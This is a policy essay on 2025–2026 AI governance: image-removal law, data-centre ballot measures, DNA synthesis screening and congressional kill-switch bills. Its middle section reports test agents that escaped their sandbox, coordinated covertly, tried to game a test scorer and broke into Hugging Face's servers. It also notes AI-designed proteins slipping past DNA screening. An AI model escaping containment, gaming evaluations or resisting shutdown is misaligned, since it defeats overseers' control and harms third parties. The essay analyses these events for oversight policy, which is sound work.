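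The Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to several platforms on 19 May 2026, the day the removal duty began. The letters show that officials are enforcing the law, but they don't show whether platforms remove most images in time. The duty also applies only after someone has published an image. By the standard used here, the remedy was deployable, but its effect on the harm was largely unproven.

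Minnesota tried to address the problem at an earlier stage by banning "nudification" technology itself. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, despises the apps but thinks the ban is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Like Congress, Minnesota's legislators passed a law with these kinds of victims in mind. If Masnick is right, their remedy lacked a sound legal basis, which caused trouble only after the law passed.

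### Data centres and the power to say no

Local governments decide what people may build where, a power the US Supreme Court upheld in 1926 in a case from Euclid, Ohio. A century later, other Ohio towns used it against data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. A large data centre also needs approval to connect to the electricity grid. A Texas law of June 2025 makes customers who want 75 megawatts or more help pay for their connection, and many newer customers of this size must accept power cuts in an emergency. Texas followed this with a pause in August 2026.

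On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Counts differ, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry's one clear victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

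Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that all the other places either banned construction or halted every planned facility. Many of the measures were narrower. A common version sets a limit of 25 megawatts, about the average demand of 20,000 American homes, and some restrictions last only 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes one of the strictest, a ten-year ban in Kansas on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse.

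Voters' reasons were mostly practical. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists electricity bills first, followed by noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy about projects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, the poll doesn't show how many voters were worried about AI itself and how many about their power bills.

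These restrictions have barely slowed construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have permission. Owners of existing data centres may benefit, since the limits keep out competitors and could let them charge higher rents. Tom's Hardware also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a 25-megawatt limit.

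Zoning is a good remedy for noise but a poor one for electricity prices. A town that refuses a data centre may still pay more for power if the next county accepts it, because both draw on the same grid. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal bill that would direct regulators to protect households from these costs.

Limits on data centres do even less about loss of control, since town councils don't inspect the models running inside. Some politicians have combined the two causes anyway. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, also called for a pause in AI development.

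### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send a supplier the sequence as a text file of the letters A, C, G and T, and the supplier makes the molecule. Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* how orders are screened first. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

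Comparing only the DNA letters would miss many matches. Cells read DNA in triplets, each standing for one building block of a protein, and several triplets can stand for the same block, so two quite different sequences may produce an identical protein. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how federal guidance dealt with this. Under that guidance, suppliers should translate each of the two strands from each of its three possible starting points and compare the six resulting protein sequences with known proteins, as well as checking the DNA itself. If the closest match is to a regulated pathogen or toxin, and no harmless organism matches equally well, someone should follow it up.

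The second condition exists because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. Shorter pieces of DNA are shared more often, which is why screening short orders produces so many false alarms.

### Seventeen years of voluntary screening

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York showed they could make a working poliovirus without starting from a natural one. Some DNA suppliers were already screening orders or began to soon afterwards. In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter had a small, altered fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. By the end of that year, a US government advisory board had recommended that federally funded researchers use only suppliers that screen orders.

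The government chose voluntary guidance, issued in 2010. Suppliers that ignored it could win orders by being faster and cheaper, as Gammack complains. Even suppliers that screened could miss dangerous orders. In 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

Biden's AI order of October 2023 helped advance a screening rule that advocates had wanted since before OpenAI was founded. The order's drafters worried that AI would help people design or make dangerous organisms, and six months later the White House published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding.

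AI also exposed a weakness in the remedy. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, led from Microsoft, published a test in *Science*. They used openly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs were good at catching the originals but missed many of the variants. After developers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the variants that a computer predicted were most likely to still work. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so these predictions weren't tested in a lab.

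The people who maintain the software fixed much of the problem before the paper came out, which is fairly encouraging, but the result is less encouraging for any rule that relies on a fixed list of sequences. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, think newer AI systems and laboratory techniques already make further changes necessary. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening, and say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust enough.

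### Where mandatory screening stands

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he also removed the basis for the screening framework. In May 2025 he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They did so 15 months late. The old framework's second stage, which would require suppliers to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, still had a start date of 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to find such sequences hadn't appeared.

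The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more letters with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify customers, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must block jobs that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

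NIST will also test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This improves significantly on earlier policy, which mostly relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without good ways to measure what screening catches, a mandate could become a paperwork exercise.

The policy doesn't cover private laboratories that take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Wang (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, says that machines already in use are exempt and that people can obtain a pathogen without ordering its DNA.

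Bills in both chambers of Congress would require screening of every order of synthetic nucleic acids sold in the United States, but neither has passed. The European Commission proposed a similar mandate in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

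### Victims, costs, opponents and tools

How quickly each remedy advanced depends a great deal on when one starts counting.

| Danger | Existing tool | First serious attention | Adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images shared without consent | Removal requests, used for copyright since 1998 | First federal bill to make it a crime, 2016; the Take It Down bill, June 2024 | May 2025 | Nearly 9 years, or 11 months |
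| Local costs of data centres | Zoning and grid approvals | Large local disputes from about 2022 | More than 300 local bans and over 40 ballot measures by November 2026 | About 4 years, and less in many towns |
| Biological weapons made from ordered DNA | Screening by suppliers since the early 2000s | Advisory board's recommendation, December 2006; Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Framework of April 2024, replaced in November 2026 | Over 17 years, or 6 months |

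The shorter times fit the idea that a risk moves ahead quickly when a remedy is available. The longer ones count against it. The DNA case especially shows that an available remedy wasn't enough, since suppliers were already screening and a federal board had recommended roughly today's rule.

Visible victims help explain the law on intimate images. Berry told her story to senators, and few of them wanted to vote against her. But the DNA policy advanced without any victims of a synthetic pathogen to testify, perhaps because the pandemic had made people more worried about laboratories.

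Local costs explain much of the data centre case but neither of the other two. Voters could see the increase in their monthly electricity bills and knew which data centre to blame.

Organised opposition was weak in two of the cases. Large platforms supported the Take It Down Act, and DNA suppliers had asked for binding rules. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, which FAI helped to organise, asking Congress for mandatory screening. AI companies can support a duty on DNA suppliers much more easily than one on themselves. Data centres are the exception. According to a campaign group cited by Mother Jones, technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 and still lost. The group has an interest in that figure, but opposition was clearly strong. Citizens had put more than half of the measures on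 the ballot, so companies couldn't stop those by persuading a committee.

Mehta and Hopkins use Kingdon's three streams to explain the progress of DNA screening. They count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. They treat this increase as evidence that a policy window is open, which is the circular reasoning that Kingdon's critics object to. Many of the 18 actions were letters, reports, or bills that never passed.

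Biden's AI order is a better comparison because it contained both the reporting rule for large training runs and the basis for DNA screening. Trump revoked both on the same day. Less than four months later he ordered a stronger version of the screening rule, and he never brought back the reporting rule. Screening had existing software, experienced staff and suppliers who wanted it. But it also appealed to Republicans who blamed risky virus research for the pandemic, and Trump's new order was mainly about that research. Companies could have reported their training runs without any new technology, so readiness can't fully explain the difference.

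These three cases also can't show how often a ready remedy leads to action, since they were chosen because governments acted. Britain still hasn't required AI companies to report serious incidents, although doing so needs no new technology. Several governments have required labels even though these are still easy to remove.

Readiness seems to make more difference after adoption. The Federal Trade Commission could start enforcing the removal duty the day it took effect, while the EU had to postpone its high-risk duties partly because the standards weren't finished. DNA screening could still start on time or be delayed. NIST has until October 2027 to write standards and test the software, and the policy makes that work "subject to the availability of funding".

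## July to December 2026: rogue-agent incidents and the bills in Congress

The measures that advanced in 2025 and 2026 had little to do with loss of control. Governments had no ready remedy for it and no well-known incident to cite. They got such an incident on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running software and choosing each next step. Two days after the disclosure, members of Congress introduced two bills on the most capable models.

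### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software. It had relaxed some safeguards to find out what the models could do, but it intended each agent to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found ways onto the internet and used a shared internal service as a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up work.

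Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and from 10 July they used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers.

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's scorer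 didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its agents had been carrying out attacks for more than a week without the company realising, until a security alert exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping them that day, so the loss of control wasn't complete.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff wiped the board when they rebuilt the shared service after an outage, but the people leading the rebuild didn't know what the board was. OpenAI is the only public source for this part of the story. Fortune (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at the week of the attack, and they didn't assess its safeguards.

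In late July OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services during the attack, and for a few more in other tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. The total is a poor measure of how often agents do something dangerous, because it includes faked results, which are much less serious than break-ins.

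### Attention without a vote

Unlike ChatGPT's release, the Hugging Face attack was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it harmed a particular company and suggested that much worse harm was possible. Politicians used it immediately. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as the kind of incident that shouldn't stay "behind closed doors".

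An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP. In the November exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres important to their vote. Neither figure is about rogue agents in particular, and by September the heads of AI companies were also issuing their own warnings. The polls show that legislators had a worried public, but not how much the attack contributed to that worry.

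Concern in Congress didn't lead to decisions. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no bill had enough support and that Republican senators had barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House task force on AI, was still hoping for a November hearing on his bill. In December, AP attributed the new urgency partly to the Nvidia hearings, which were about a different problem.

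### Bills that were already written

The California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran had drafted the AI Kill Switch Act before the attack became public. The text on Lieu's website has a printing stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. News reports nevertheless presented the bill as a response to the attack, and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported critics' view that it was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The attack gave the sponsors an opening to promote a remedy they already had, much as Kingdon would expect.

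The substance of the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, also predates the attack. It appeared in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the sponsors later split into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act, not in June as Crowell & Moring state.

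An older Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, already listed loss of control among the incidents it was meant to address, according to Congress Docket. Crowell & Moring date a framework by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to July. They also describe a framework by Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and two bills on liability for AI agents, all of which were circulating by 18 November.

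| Proposal | Date | Danger named | Main requirement | Do the means exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | 2025 | Loss of control, weapons, attacks on infrastructure | Testing by the Energy Department | Partly, since tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft 4 June 2026, bill 23 July | An incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | Mostly, but nobody can measure "acceptable" risk |
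| AI Kill Switch Act | Text 13 July 2026, bill 23 July | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | A shutdown capability, incident reports, emergency orders | For copies the company runs, but not for others |
| Warner's framework | July 2026 | Unverified models and software that bypasses safety controls | Testing led by NIST and a ban on such software | Partly, for the same reason as the first bill |
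| Cantwell's framework | By mid-November 2026 | Loss of control of agents, dangerous cyber abilities, failed safeguards, unsafe recursive self-improvement | Prompt incident reports | Yes, once officials define a reportable incident |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | By mid-November 2026 | Hacking by AI agents | A right to sue operators and developers | Yes, though the company holds most of the evidence |

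Recursive self-improvement, in Cantwell's list, means AI systems doing the work of building more capable AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next.

### Reports, verifiers and lawsuits

Incident reporting is the most ready to use of these remedies, and the attack strengthens the case for it. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If such a rule had applied when OpenAI's team saw the agents' messages in late May, a report could have been due about a month before the attack. But someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise that the messages were reportable, and the company says its leaders didn't understand the messages' significance until much later.

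California's narrower reporting rule probably didn't fill the gap, since nobody was hurt.

A company's report also gives only the company's account of events. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and examine their training data. OpenAI voluntarily allowed some of this, but it set the limits.

The FRONTIER Act would require more than reporting. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as a level where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

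This is more ambitious than the audits Illinois will require, which check whether companies follow their own plans. It also requires a measurement nobody knows how to make. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. On money alone, the model should pass if the chance of that accident is below 1%. But a verifier has no reliable way to tell whether the chance of an accident that has never happened is 0.1% or 5%, so it can't determine whether the model should pass.

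The non-profit Fathom (2026), which has long promoted this kind of verification, argues that Congress shouldn't write one testing method into law, because competing verifiers can improve their methods and lose their licences if their work fails. This system could help with common failures, where everyone can see which verifier was wrong, but it would help much less with a rare catastrophe, since a careless verifier might have a clean record for years.

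The liability bills avoid the measurement problem because a court would examine an actual break-in, and developers would decide how to prevent the next one. Federal hacking law fits these cases poorly because it mostly concerns people who break in on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. A clear right to sue would make companies take ordinary break-ins more seriously. But companies could be sued only after the damage was done, and none could pay for a catastrophe.

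### What a shutdown order could reach

A kill switch sounds like the simplest remedy in these bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. It would apply to companies that sell access to a model and earned at least $500 million from it the year before, if developing the model used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices.

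The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Besides the deaths and damage in the table, that includes a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company, rather than officials, would carry out the order. Officials would then check that it had. Asking the department to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order, and defying it could cost the company $20 million a day.

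How much an order could achieve depends on where the copies of a model are. A trained model is a large file, and companies run many copies of it at once on different servers. A developer that runs all the copies itself can stop them. But cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres. The act would cover a cloud company directly if the company earned enough from a model. Otherwise, to stop those copies, the developer would need the cloud company's cooperation or a contract that let the developer cut them off.

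Nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded. When officials update the act's definitions, they must consider how developers release their models, but the act has no provision for copies a developer no longer controls. Some strong downloadable models would also fall below the $100 million cost threshold. The main phase of training for DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, that phase would cost about $17 million.

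The act sensibly treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. But an order to the developer would stop only the developer's copies. It would not also stop a copy that the model or a thief had already put on a server abroad.

A switch may also fail on the developer's own servers. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights over one of the company's research clusters. If a stop command must pass through machines that an agent controls, the agent might block it. Companies can keep the controls on separate systems or, as a last resort, cut the power, but nobody has shown how well these measures work against a very capable model that acts to keep itself running.

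Shutting down a widely used model would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. For example, a hospital's booking system and a bank's fraud checks might both depend on the same model. The act lets officials begin with smaller steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. An earlier version is useful only if the company keeps it ready and has enough chips to run it, and if customers' software still works with it.

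The act's timetable makes this harder. The department would have 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down. Companies could therefore have to comply before they had any official advice on how to do so, which is similar to what went wrong with the EU's high-risk rules.

### Whether it would have stopped the July attack

The act's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the attack, whereas the act targets systems offered to customers.

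Neither point is conclusive. Under the act, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Their first unauthorised messages also came during training, which isn't obviously a test. OpenAI would qualify as a covered company through the products it sells, so the shutdown duty might also extend to its unreleased models. Lawyers could argue about this for months, which is a serious weakness in an emergency power. The sponsors could fix it by explicitly covering internal models and ending the exemption once a system leaves its test environment.

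The FRONTIER Act covers internal use. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one. But the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, with 50 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion of damage, and the Hugging Face attack fell far short of that threshold. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under the act, but the government probably couldn't have ordered the company to stop development.

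Even a perfectly drafted power to order shutdowns would have done little in July, and better monitoring would have helped much more. OpenAI could stop its agents and did so once it noticed them. Officials wouldn't have known which company to give the order to until 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyberattack. He is right about this case. He also said that by most accounts the system had done what it was directed to do. That description looks much weaker after the August reports, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that doing so was probably unauthorised.

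Thierer also worries that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. That can happen with any standard, but it is a poor reason to let a company sell a powerful model that it can't turn off. The duty to keep a working off switch is worth having for slower emergencies, such as a released model that keeps helping people with attacks, but its supporters shouldn't present it as the solution to what happened in July.

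### The administration's case and the September accord

President Trump argues that the government doesn't need new laws. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. AP reports that he also sees the industry as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument, saying that companies can slow down on their own if they think they should, while a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

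Johnson's first point has some merit, since OpenAI delayed some training and tightened its controls after the attack though no law required it. But Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, which suggests that voluntary slowdowns may not last. His point about China is an argument against a moratorium, which neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act would impose, and a duty to report break-ins would barely slow AI companies down.

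The administration supports some oversight. In March it sent Congress a legislative framework on issues such as protecting children, electricity costs and intellectual property. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* mentions an executive order from early June that asked companies for early access to their models. Hawley said in September that the government was already doing some testing informally and that his bill would formalize it.

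On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord calls for auditors, internal controls and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Its main commitments are voluntary and no court can enforce the accord, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves room for regulation later.

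That was largely a choice. A president can't create a general licensing system for AI without Congress, but Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report their safety tests and needed no new law. If the government has as much power over these companies as Trump claims, he could have used some of it to back the accord.

The accord shows the usual signs of a placebo policy. A company that ignores it faces no penalty, and nobody has to check whether the danger has fallen. Trump promised to name someone to oversee it, and outside auditors could uncover real problems if companies gave them enough access. The accord may still be a first step, because companies that have publicly accepted auditors will find it harder to call mandatory audits unworkable. As of December it is mostly symbolic, and Johnson's argument that companies can police themselves shows how it could help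 delay a law.

### Prepared proposals or political will

Before the attack, people who wanted stricter AI policy were already arguing about what held it back. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the writer gabsherm argued that Congress legislates quickly after a crisis and mostly uses texts that already exist. A three-page Treasury draft set the terms of the 2008 bank rescue. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, many of a cybersecurity commission's recommendations were included in a 2022 law on reporting attacks. On this view, advocates had written enough AI proposals but hadn't got them to the right people early enough.

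*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, counted 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed loss of control or AI with broad human-level abilities, and only about three who would push for safety even if it harmed their own interests. He thought most powerful officials were unworried because nobody had ever talked seriously with them about catastrophic risk. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since his organisation exists to hold such conversations.

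The months after July strongly suggest that Congress had enough proposals. The Kill Switch Act had a finished text before anyone announced the break-in, and the FRONTIER Act had a long public draft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* had recommended better testing and incident reporting in May. The proposals also had well-placed supporters. Obernolte runs the House task force on AI, and in November House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

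The crisis laws that gabsherm describes also had the support or acceptance of the president of the day. Treasury officials wrote the bank rescue. In 2026 the president and the Speaker both opposed new restrictions, and preparation by outsiders could not replace their support.

So political will explains more, though not quite in the way the CeSIA essay suggests. More conversations might win over members of Congress who haven't thought about the subject, but Trump and Johnson had already heard the warnings, including from the heads of the AI companies, and rejected them.

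It doesn't seem to have mattered much that parts of the remedies weren't ready. Congressional leaders accepted the Chip Security Act in December although location checks were still unproven, and the bill served a goal many Republicans already had. It is too early to say that the attack led to nothing, because less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and the law that followed SolarWinds took about 15 months.

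### Where the bills stood in December

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. AP reported on 4 December that the leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and a kill switch, but that there was no clear agreement on which a final bill should contain. Some members want to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

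Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ended, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

The hardest dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have done. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the June draft, which would also have overridden state laws, did too little about the dangers. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protects people more than the federal one. Lieu is writing a testing and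 audit bill on the same principle.

Trahan's change would be better for safety because states could go beyond the federal rules if those turned out to be weak. But a single national standard is the main thing the FRONTIER Act offers companies and Republicans such as Obernolte, who hasn't said whether he would support the new version. Trump could veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

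## 2025 to 2026: proposals to slow, cap or ban advanced AI

The bills before Congress in December 2026 mostly concern how companies test their models, report accidents and shut systems down. Other proposals concern how fast companies may build more capable models, or whether they may build them at all. These range from a two-week wait inside one company to a permanent ban, and most depend on measurements or inspections that do not yet work.

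### From a prohibition to a request for tools

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter proposing a pause, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly outperforms every human at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

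Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, this one included a remedy, but governments could not have deployed it. The signatories did not say who would judge the consensus or measure the support, and no one had a test that could show in advance whether a company's next model would be superintelligent.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published in July 2026, made a smaller request, asking governments to help develop the tools for slowing AI. These might include a shared measure of how capable a model is, ways to check what other companies and countries are training, and legal powers to act on the results.

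People who ask for a slowdown have to argue that the danger already justifies giving up some of AI's benefits or some of a lead over China, while those who ask for the tools only have to argue that it might one day. A senator who thinks the warnings are probably exaggerated can still vote to fund the research, much as a sceptical company can accept an if-then commitment. Governments routinely fund research, so they can also grant this request immediately.

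Governments can grant a request for tools and still never slow AI development. Officials could even cite the unfinished research as a reason to delay a decision. Such a request works best if it sets a date by which governments must decide whether to use the tools.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the letter's phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

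He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught developers little about how to control later systems. Today's models show the relevant faults, and he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

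This is a good argument about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, but it is weaker about the other things a pause might have been for. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to use a pause to develop shared rules and outside audits. Three years later, governments still have no agreed measure of AI capability and few trained inspectors, and Britain has no legal right to examine a model. Officials could have worked on all of these without a more powerful model to study. Amodei could fairly reply that rules written in 2023 would have suited chatbots and not agents.

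Dario Amodei also rejects a pause now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. His worry about authoritarian states would then largely disappear, so his case would rest on the benefits and his confidence in safe development. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay for that confidence.

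In September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits agreed among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Competitors may break competition law if they agree among themselves to hold back products, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination will need government support.

### Five principles and a waiting period

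In November Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
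- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to that of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Regulators could block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the newest idea. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could extend it. During that time the company could use the model for safety work but not to develop its next frontier model, so human researchers could study the model before it was used to build its successor.

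How much this slows a company depends on how quickly it produces new models. If it finished a much better model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would mean that its capability researchers always had to use the previous one. If AI shortened the cycle to 45 days, they would have to use a model two generations old. The rule therefore becomes stricter as self-improvement speeds up, which makes sense for a rule meant to limit that speed.

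A company could easily evade the rule by making several small improvements, none large enough to trigger the waiting period. Safety and capability research also overlap, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. And a company can still use the previous model to help build the next one, so the wait delays recursive self-improvement without preventing it.

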